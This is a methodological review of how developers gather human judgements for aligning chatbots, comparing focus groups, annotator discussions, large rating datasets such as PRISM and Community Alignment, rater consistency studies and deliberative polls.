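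Participants rarely called the chatbot's answers about disabled people offensive or toxic. They objected that the characters were passive, that the stories treated disability as something to fix, and that the answers seemed to reflect little knowledge of disabled people's lives. When a character in a wheelchair could only watch his friends play basketball, participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball exists.

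Focus groups can improve crowdwork tasks by finding out what to ask raters. A crowdworker asked whether the story about the little girl is "toxic" could honestly answer no, and the developer would never learn what was wrong with it. In a follow-up survey, Gadiraju's participants suggested 33 other descriptions, including "dehumanizing" and "assumptive". The researchers condensed what they had heard into six questions for future raters, such as how far a statement violates a person's autonomy or discourages their abilities.

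The study does not show that discussion was necessary for this. Participants used many of the same words when they filled in the survey alone, but by then they had already been in a group. The survey's multiple-choice ratings could have shown how often people found an answer stereotypical but not toxic, but the researchers used them only to prompt reflection and did not analyse them. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) used a survey instead of groups, and 190 people rated and explained ableist harm. AI models rated toxicity lower than disabled people did, and the models' explanations lacked nuance. People can evidently explain such harms without a discussion, though nobody has tested whether their explanations are as good.

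Researchers can check some focus-group complaints against the model's output. Gadiraju's participants said that the chatbot was fixated on physical disability. When the researchers counted the descriptions it used for prompts that had not named a disability, wheelchairs were the most common. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports a similar complaint from eight focus groups, in which a total of 25 disabled people discussed AI-generated images. The two studies had different participants and looked at different kinds of model, so it is unlikely that a few talkative people in one study invented the problem.

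A single session records people's first reactions to a set of answers, but some objections may emerge only with regular use. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), researchers held weekly one-hour workshops with queer artists. Participants used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E through a website that recorded their prompts and the responses. When an artist raised a complaint in a workshop, the researchers could look up the exchange that prompted it instead of relying on the artist's memory.

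In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) let participants supply the cases. Twelve people who used language models for research kept a diary for two weeks, noting when a model's response did not fit the situation. They then discussed their entries in four workshops of about three hours each. Many entries described simple failures, such as invented sources or faulty code that the model had confidently presented as a fix. Others were less obvious. One participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another had planned a study with vulnerable people, and the chatbot had suggested involving them during mental health crises.

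These complaints look quite different from those in *STELA*, which weakly supports the suspicion that the choice of conversations shaped Bergman's rules. The support is weak because the people and the tasks differed too. Arzberger's participants came from the researchers' own academic networks, and academics are especially likely to notice a false reference. They also discussed how they wanted to respond to bad answers, and some didn't want to help correct the model. One group considered not using it a legitimate choice, a view that people can't express when their task is to pick the better of two answers.

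### Reaching agreement, and the two studies with in-person sessions

Bergman and colleagues also say that *STELA* was not fully deliberative, because it did not require agreement. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) did ask for agreement in *CALMA*. To find out which qualities matter in a chatbot that helps high school students with history, they recruited 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals in India.

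Participants first chatted with the model and labelled its answers in their own words. The MIT students' labels for one paragraph about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Each person later chose and defined three important qualities. The group discussed these choices and wrote a shared list with definitions. Finally, participants privately rated their agreement with the definitions and ranked the qualities again.

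In this design, participants do much of the work that Bergman's researchers did for *STELA*, including the merging. The Indian group debated whether "fact" and "citation" were one quality or two. One person argued that any factual claim should have a citation, and another that students also need to know which ideology an interpretation comes from. The final list kept "citation" separate and included "fact/power", which requires a response to indicate how its sources align with different centres of power. An outside researcher would be unlikely to think of that category, and a reader who had not heard the discussion might struggle to apply it.

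The private rankings from before and after the discussion could show how much it changed people's priorities, but Soni and colleagues do not report the shifts. They report that the MIT students found the discussion helpful for reaching consensus, while the Indian participants were divided. Some of the latter blamed the lack of time, and others their own inflexibility.

The six MIT students in this final discussion met in person, while the 12 Indian participants met online. Soni and colleagues think that the students benefited from non-verbal cues and a stronger sense of community. But with half as many people in their group, each student could also speak for twice as long in a session of the same length, and the online group lost time to technical problems. The groups also came from different countries and occupations. Any of these differences could explain why one group reached agreement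 more easily.

Arzberger and colleagues held one of their four workshops in person and noticed no clear difference between it and the other three. This is not strong evidence that the venue makes no difference, because they mainly analysed the diaries, written reflections and designs that participants produced. They did not systematically code the transcripts, where a difference in how people talked to each other would be most likely to show.

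### Annotators who discuss their labels

Discussion can also be part of ordinary labelling work. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, followed six annotators, four of them neurodivergent, who judged whether sentences from social media were hostile to autistic people. They labelled sentences alone, met to discuss the ones they disagreed about, and then labelled a new set. After several rounds, they relabelled sentences together in a video session and designed their own labels. The task closely resembles safety rating for AI models, although the sentences were not chatbot answers.

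On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement rose from about −0.3 in the first round to 0.2 in the second, and eventually reached a moderate level. The discussions showed that they had disagreed because some looked for slurs, others tried to work out who had written the sentence, and others asked what harm it might do. A developer who didn't know this might have attributed the disagreement to carelessness.

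Rizvi's team also revised the labels and their definitions between rounds, and each round used different sentences. Any of these changes, or the discussion, could have raised agreement. Higher agreement also does not mean better labels, since the annotators may have come to share a mistake.

The group seems to have influenced its members. One annotator changed their label for a sentence about "atypical" responses in autistic children from implicitly to explicitly ableist after discussions of how such words treat non-autistic people as the norm, which looks like learning. But annotators also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in a group, and preferred "unrelated". For some sentences, half of them had individually chosen "ableist but not anti-autistic", while the groups used only "explicitly anti-autistic". The annotators may have persuaded each other, but they may also have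 been uncomfortable telling colleagues that a sentence about autism was harmless when those colleagues might find it hurtful. Private labels after each discussion, like the second ratings in *STELA*, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The annotators also asked to change labels they had given before a discussion. If their new labels were better, a dataset that keeps everyone's first answer contains some judgements the annotators themselves would reject.

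### What a small group can establish

A focus group can show that a concern exists, and it does not need many people to do so. If a share p of a community would raise a concern, the probability that at least one of n participants raises it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Bergman's Latino groups had nine participants in total and the women's groups had 12, out of 44 in the whole study. The formula gives these probabilities:

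| Share who would raise the concern | 9 people | 12 people | 44 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 22% | 59% |
| 5% | 37% | 46% | 90% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% | 99% |
| 20% | 87% | 93% | Over 99% |

A study of this size will therefore find most common concerns but can easily miss a rare one, so a missing rule does not mean that nobody cares about the issue. The calculation treats participants as independent random draws from the community, but a vendor recruited them, and all lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. Discussion could make a concern more likely to come up if one person's story reminds another of something similar, or less likely if the group stays on the first speaker's subject.

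A small focus group gives only weak evidence of how common a concern is. If exactly one of 12 randomly chosen people raises a concern, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the community who would raise it runs from about 0.2% to 38%. Counting how many people make a point during a discussion is even less informative, since people who agree with a point often don't repeat it. Developers can get a better estimate by asking a larger sample about the concern in a survey.

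It is also unclear how much of these groups' output came from discussion. Selected people, open questions and plenty of time might have been enough to produce the same results. Bergman's participants wrote down their reasons before they met, so the team already has material for a partial test. Coders could draft one list of rules from the written reasons and another from the transcripts, without knowing which source was which, and compare the lists. Rules found only in the transcripts might have come from the discussion, though people also say more in 90 minutes than they write in 30. A stricter test would be to interview other members of the same communities individually about the same conversations, giving each person as long to speak as they would have in a group.

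## Large datasets from remote raters, and how stable their answers are

Remote rating can provide the large samples that focus groups lack. The biggest public datasets contain judgements from thousands of people in several countries, along with details about them. But the raters work alone and usually judge each answer only once. A large sample makes the average precise, but individual raters may still judge the same answer differently if asked again.

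### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023 from 1,500 people recruited through Prolific. Participants first completed a survey about their background and values, wrote their own instructions for how an AI model should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The whole task took each participant 70 minutes on average.

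The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider that showed no number. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. In total, participants scored 68,371 answers.

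After each conversation, participants also rated their reasons for choosing the winning model. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had called important in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the subject, the models or the task may have caused the mismatch. Whatever the cause, people who write principles for a chatbot in the abstract may not choose answers that follow them.

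The census-matched British and American samples had a target of at least 300 people each. For other countries, the researchers ran 33 studies with quotas that gave each world region similar weight, because Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. Participants were born in 75 countries, but the sample still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English.

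Participants chose their own subjects, so they rarely rated answers to the same question. Some questions did recur, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked in some version. Preferences still differed among people who asked the same question.

The model rankings are out of date, but how much they varied is still of interest. They compare systems from 2023, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, which the researchers had told to answer in 50 words or fewer. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. GPT models did worse than on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, where more of the questions concern coding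 and other practical tasks. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models had fairly similar support, so even 100 people, more than twice the number in Bergman's study, could not reliably identify the best of them.

### Letting a few people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for a whole population. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from one of the matched samples and selected the model the group rated highest on average. They then looked up the whole sample's average rating of that model. They repeated the draw many times to see how often a group of each size made a poor choice for everyone else. They did the same with groups of 100 men, 100 white people, and 100 people aged 45 or over.

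Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also did worse than mixed groups of 100. For any target average rating, the men were no more likely than the mixed groups to choose a model that reached it. Groups of 100 white people did at least as well as mixed groups for the population as a whole, but their choices were worse for non-white participants, which a developer looking only at the overall average would have missed.

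A draw of ten people is about the size of two focus groups, so the experiment suggests that a couple of groups are too few to rely on when choosing a model. But it probably overstates the advantage of larger draws, because each matched sample had only a few hundred members, and a draw of 100 therefore included many of the people whose ratings the researchers then used to judge its choice. The people in the simulated groups also did not talk to each other, and Kirk and colleagues note that group deliberation may lead to different outcomes from collecting data one person at a time.

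No model satisfied most people. In the American sample, the most popular model received the top score only 45% of the time when it competed with up to three others. Picking at random among four answers would select it about 25% of the time. Its 45% share could only fall if it had to beat all 20 rivals at once.

The 45% could occur even if people's values do not conflict. If four answers are about equally good, people who want exactly the same thing will still choose different ones. So will people whose scores vary from one moment to the next.

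### Community Alignment

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person might want comfort that draws on their faith, another secular advice. If all the answers shown are secular, raters' choices can't reveal this difference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta collected in 2025 with this problem in mind.

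The work had two parts, with different participants. The first was a survey of 15,000 adults recruited by the polling company YouGov, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Each respondent saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The researchers selected the other three so that one was balanced and two leaned towards opposite values.

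Most of the prompts contrasted traditional with secular values, or "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, with "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. Both contrasts are familiar from international research on values. Within every country, respondents' choices varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of respondents had scores within the models' range.

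That comparison leaves out every case in which a respondent chose the default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which made the options unbalanced. The 41% therefore reflects people's preferences only when they rejected an ordinary model's answer.

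The exclusion also leaves little data per person. About seven of the 20 prompts concerned each contrast, so an American's score on a given contrast is typically based on about three choices. Someone who chose at random three times between traditional, balanced and secular answers would score at or near one of the extremes about 30% of the time. Some of the variety between respondents may therefore be due to chance.

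The problem with the models' answers is better established. Developers usually generate several answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly with some randomness, and each answer tends to express the model's usual outlook. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all the answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of four-answer sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

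The researchers then tested whether varied answers help a model learn. They took the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge choose between answers as though it always held the same value. After training on choices between PRISM's original answers, a small Llama model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with its untrained version, where 50% would mean no change. After the same training with varied answers, it did so in 81%. The varied answers all came from one model, while the originals came from 21. An AI judge that sticks to one value is easier to learn from than a person, so the experiment does not show how much a model would learn from human raters.

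For the dataset itself, Meta hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform. They made 233,319 comparisons. In the first turn of a conversation, they chose among four answers, three deliberately varied and one default. In later turns, all four were varied. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see how opinion divides.

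The instructions told annotators to rely solely on their own opinion and not to be influenced by news, social media or what others might value, which is nearly the opposite of what participants are asked to do in a deliberative session. Annotators also completed ten training tasks, some with only one relevant answer to test their attention, and the project removed more than 350 people who failed repeated checks.

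Unlike the YouGov sample, the annotators were not nationally representative. The vendor missed several of its demographic targets. In India, 69% of annotators were men, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

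### Tuning models on different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether group differences matter for a trained model. Its 1,095 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that participants would see some bad ones. All groups rated answers from the same pool, so the differences between groups could not come from their choice of subject, as they might in PRISM.

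Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than differences in points on the scale.

People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on the same kind of scale as Rizvi's. A model tuned on women's ratings therefore learns from women who often disagree with each other.

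Ali and colleagues tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better than those tuned on men's.

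The experiment shows that changing the raters changes the model, even when the prompts stay the same, but it doesn't rank the groups' judgement. Conservatives and Black participants had already found the original answers more emotionally aware, so their ratings may have given a weaker signal for changing the models.

How developers process the ratings matters too. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point one. These are relative reductions, so they can't be compared directly with the differences between groups, which are in percentage points. But they are a good reason to keep the individual ratings. With an average of about three raters per answer, a majority vote often discards one person's view.

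### Do people give the same score twice?

All these studies treat a rating as evidence of a stable opinion. Survey researchers have doubted this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave at another time. Many respondents seemed to have no real opinion. Fishkin's case for deliberation starts from a similar claim, which researchers can check by having people rate the same item more than once.

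Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

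Both figures are imperfect measures of instability. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In most of the other pairs, the rater gave different scores to different answers, as the task required. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% when the same cutoffs are applied to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

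The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it records. The 240 "inconsistent" cases include about 106 in which the rater scored the worse prompt in one of these four pairs more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. These make up 27% of the 392 ratings of the four pairs.

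The other three pairs are a fairer test, because each makes essentially the same request in different words:

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
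| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

One person gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. Raters were much more consistent on the harmless question about executives. Whether two prompts count as "the same request" is a matter of judgement, and only one researcher made that judgement. The first reactor prompt is about ignoring alarms and the second is about suppressing automatic shutdown, so a rater could sincerely find one more worrying.

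### Four explanations for a changed score

A changed score can have several causes, and they call for different responses. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of rating. They applied this scheme to the 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and responds only because the task demands it | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
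| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be settled | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

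The researchers would exclude or give less weight to non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it produces artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

These 44 cases illustrate the categories but don't show how common each one is. The researchers selected them because the scores differed, which excluded every steady rating, probably including most genuine preferences. They also inferred the category largely from the content, without asking the raters. They reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of generic conversation as non-attitudes. Most of the 44 cases concern greetings, thanks and simple facts, and only four involve contested values, so they provide little evidence about Fishkin's claim that people lack settled views on hard questions.

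Some of the pairs may come from a single occasion. After the first turn, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model, and for a short remark the two could easily be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you that mentions investment tips, and the same reply is unlikely to have appeared in two conversations. If the rater saw both copies side by side, they might have scored them 100 and 50 because they believed the task required a winner. The difference in scores would then come from a fault in the task and couldn't show whether opinions last.

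Consistency checks can also miss differences in how raters interpret a question. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every check while answering different questions. Rizvi's annotators had a disagreement of this kind, which became apparent when they talked.

### Inattention and noise

The simplest alternative explanation is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that they vary with wording and content. This makes it unlikely that a few careless people account for all the inconsistencies. But someone can pass an attention check and still stop paying attention when asked to score a greeting, and more of the 44 cases were generic exchanges than any other type of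 content. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether a person had no opinion, didn't bother to give it, or had an AI model answer for them.

The slider probably contributes as well. Participants in PRISM could not see the number they were giving, so they had no way to reproduce an earlier score exactly, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale makes each person's scores noisier. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, which may be steadier. A rater who scores two answers 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 another day has changed both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same answer. The consistency tests used scores, so they don't show how often raters would reverse a choice.

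Another objection is that random errors average out. In the PRISM pairs, the two scores differed by 23.7 points on average. If that difference were entirely random and the errors followed a bell curve, a single score would have an error of about 21 points, but the average of 100 people's scores would be off by only about 2. Similarly, on the prompts about app security, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points between the two wordings, but the averages were 1.1 points apart.

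For the reactor prompts, however, the averages were about 15 points apart, and more raters would not close that gap. Averaging also helps less when developers collect only one rating per comparison, as Ouyang's team mostly did, because the reward model then has to smooth out errors using similar examples elsewhere in the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues mainly reply that the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the half of raters they classed as more consistent gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that less consistent raters make the labels more permissive.

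I don't think this follows, given how the study measured consistency. It grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the spread of a person's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that person's scores. It did not use repeated ratings. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from a cautious safety question to an explicit request for help with something dangerous. One rater scores all five at 90, and another gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If their scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second rater counts as less consistent but may simply be distinguishing mild prompts from severe ones. The second rater is also more lenient on average, so the measure alone could produce the link between leniency and inconsistency.

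The flipped verdicts are also ambiguous because prompts near the cutoff for harm will flip under many changes to the panel. In the simulation, the researchers drew five raters at a time and set the cutoff at 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The experiment shows that labels from small panels are unstable, but not which labels are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing raters would improve a reward model.

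They also found that age, education, politics and personality measures explained almost none of the variation in their consistency measure. If that holds for better measures too, developers cannot solve the problem of inconsistent answers by recruiting a more reliable type of person.

### Errors that raters share

Raters who never meet may still work under the same conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) raises the concern that tired or distressed raters might judge answers differently than they would on a better day. After hours of reading about violence or self-harm, for instance, they might favour answers that offer immediate comfort.

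If a share f of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain raises their probability of preferring a certain answer by δ, the overall probability of preferring that answer rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fitted this split exactly would score the favoured answer about 0.12 higher than its rival. Hiring more people under the same conditions would not reduce the shift.

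Shared conditions can also make ratings correlated, and the design effect formula then applies even to raters who have never talked to each other. If raters work in clusters of 200 with a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

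Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data of their own. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift as a session goes on, or as raters see more distressing material, after accounting for changes in the prompts, models and instructions. If preferences do not drift, the hypothesis loses support. The same check would be useful for focus groups, whose members can tire together in a 90-minute session.

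### What more raters can and cannot add

These consistency tests don't show that discussion would produce steadier answers, because everyone who took them rated alone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine but unsettled view "may crystallize with deliberation", but only one of their 44 cases was of that kind. Discussion can't bring out a preference that someone doesn't have, for example about a greeting. To test the idea, researchers could have people rate the same answers twice, at least a week apart, and randomly assign them either to discuss the answers in between or to reread them alone for the same length of time. Second ratings taken minutes after a discussion, as in Bergman's study, can't show whether a new view lasts.

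Researchers who collect large datasets could at least measure how reliable the ratings are. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items again, in a different session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. This would catch raters who answer more or less at random. To find out whether raters understand a word such as "helpful" in the same way, they recommend interviewing 10 to 20 of them, which is close to what a focus group does.

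It takes thousands of ratings to detect a modest difference between groups, or to show that a model popular on average serves a minority badly. PRISM and Community Alignment also keep each person's ratings separate, so researchers can later combine them differently, for example by giving more weight to a group that the sample underrepresents.

But a dataset can show only what its design allowed participants to express. If 2% of people would object to something in an answer, a sample of 3,603 almost certainly includes dozens of them. Their objection will affect the scores only if they were also shown a better answer, and researchers will be able to recognise it only if participants could explain it. PRISM and Community Alignment provided comment boxes for this, but participants did not respond to one another's reasons, and nor did those in *CoVal*.

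## Experiments and polls that measure what discussion changes

To isolate the effect of discussion, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same information, time and number of ratings but no discussion. No study described here fully meets that standard, but most have some comparison group, which the focus-group studies generally lacked.

### Guidelines from crowdworkers' discussions

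Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, used discussion to improve the instructions for a rating task. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, rated either how similar two words are or how toxic a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is. Some workers saw only the item. Others also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the earlier comment that the Wikipedia comment replied to. A third group received extra guidelines instead of context. For each task, each condition had 25 workers who each rated ten of the 50 items, so about five people rated each item.

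Another 40 workers wrote the guidelines. They rated items alone, joined one or two others in a live text chat, saw where their ratings differed, and agreed on a rule to help later raters. One rule was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." After removing duplicates, the researchers added six rules to the word task and five to the toxicity task.

Raters marked the range of scores they would accept instead of a single score. A wide range means the rater finds the item ambiguous, while ranges in different places mean raters disagree. To measure disagreement, Chen and Zhang calculated the share of one rater's range that another's covers, then subtracted the share expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the share expected by chance is the length of the second rater's range. Suppose Ana would accept toxicity scores from 0.2 to 0.5 and Ben from 0.4 to 0.8. Ben's range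 covers a third of Ana's, but a randomly placed range of the same length would be expected to cover 40%, so Ben agrees with Ana slightly less than chance would predict.

The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity on the tenth of items that raters had disagreed about most. Across all 50 items, they had no significant effect in either task. Context instead reduced ambiguity, by 21.4% for word similarity and 25.7% for toxicity on the most ambiguous tenth of items.

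A tenth of 50 items is only five, and Chen and Zhang selected these five because disagreement about them had been high. Some of that disagreement probably came from an unusual mix of raters, so new raters would have disagreed less even without guidelines. The context condition is a partial check, because it also had new raters and disagreement about the same items did not fall significantly. But adding context can also create disagreement. A better check would have new raters rate the items with the original instructions.

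The rules may have done little for the other items because they were narrow or vague. The rule about policies does not help with a personal insult, and a rule that condescending statements are probably toxic leaves raters to decide what counts as condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the word rules reduced disagreement but also led raters to mark wider ranges. Chen and Zhang suspect that rules such as "opposites are similar" made raters consider kinds of similarity they had previously ignored.

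This design avoids the problem of repeated rating, since different workers took part in each condition and rated each item once. But these raters had not discussed anything, so the experiment tests the guidelines and not the discussion that produced them. A worker who thought about the same disputes alone might have written equally good rules. The experiment still shows how a developer could combine the two methods by having a few people discuss the hardest items and giving their rules to many people who rate alone.

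Khadar and colleagues (2025) compared discussion with an AI partner to live discussion between crowdworkers on two tasks: recognising sarcasm and labelling how the things named in a sentence are related. Accuracy was higher with the AI partner on the second task, where labels can be checked. This comparison can show whether the partner needs to be human, but not whether either kind of discussion is better than thinking for longer. An AI partner also has no personal experience to contribute, and many of the objections in the focus groups came from personal experience.

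### Why factual experiments seem to conflict

On questions with a known answer, researchers can check whether contact with other people makes estimates more accurate. Two well-known experiments seem to give opposite results. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that people's estimates became less diverse when they could see one another's answers. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked thousands of people at a live event to estimate factual quantities, and found that the average of a few groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

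Both results are compatible with an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

(average estimate − truth)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose four people estimate the height of a 100-metre tower as 80, 100, 110 and 310 metres. Their average is 150. If they all see this average and move halfway towards it, their estimates become 115, 125, 130 and 230. The individuals' average squared error falls from 11,150 to about 4,660, but this is entirely because the variance falls from 8,650 to about 2,160. The average is still 150. The estimates look more reliable because they are closer together, but the group knows no more than before.

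Now suppose the four talk, and one points out that a 310-metre tower would be visible from the next town. They drop that estimate and agree on the average of the other three, about 97 metres. The diversity within the group is gone, but the answer is much better because someone gave a reason and not just a number. Navajas's groups also reached their answers separately, so one group's error could cancel another's in the final average. People had already answered the questions alone, so some of the improvement may have come from considering them a second time.

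Neither experiment settles what discussion does to value judgements. The identity applies only where there is a true answer. If people's ratings of a chatbot that flirts with a user converge after discussion, the fall in variance doesn't show whether a good argument persuaded them or they merely wanted to fit in.

### The 2023 forum on chatbots

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, have held a series of deliberative polls about AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) reports that YouGov recruited the participants from its online panels and weighted each country's sample to match the population. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discussed them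 in small groups by video, and asked experts questions. Software ran the groups, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who had not spoken. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys before and after the event but did not take part.

People rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The last column of the table shows how much more the participants' average rating changed than the control group's. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

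| Proposal | Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change in rating beyond controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | Brazil | 41.6% | 30.2% | −1.15* |
| | United States | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.60* |
| They should use them if the user is informed and can delete them | Spain | 74.6% | 87.8% | +0.99* |
| | United States | 67.3% | 78.0% | +0.51* |
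| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | Spain | 45.9% | 61.5% | +0.70* |
| | United States | 47.1% | 51.7% | −0.30 |
| Informed users may use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | Germany | 25.7% | 37.2% | +0.60* |
| | United States | 37.1% | 36.6% | +0.11 |
| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside it | United States | 42.7% | 58.3% | +0.28 |

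Participants' views changed most consistently on consent. In all four countries, they became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and more willing to allow it if the user was told and could delete the conversations. Opinions about humanlike chatbots shifted strongly in Spain but hardly at all in the United States.

The percentages can make a change look larger than it was. American support for restricting entertaining chatbots rose by 15.6 points, but most of this rise corresponds to a fall in "don't know" answers, from 23.5% to 12.9%. Opposition fell by only 2.7 points. The participants' average rating rose by 0.58, but the control group's rose by 0.30, and the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance.

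### What the control group can show

Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in four countries, which makes 144 comparisons. Thirty differences were statistically significant: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the event did change some opinions. In the other 114 comparisons, participants' ratings did not change detectably more than the controls' ratings.

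Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also noteworthy, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This may make such opinions more legitimate as a basis for policy. However, the first survey would have been enough for a developer who only needs the average.

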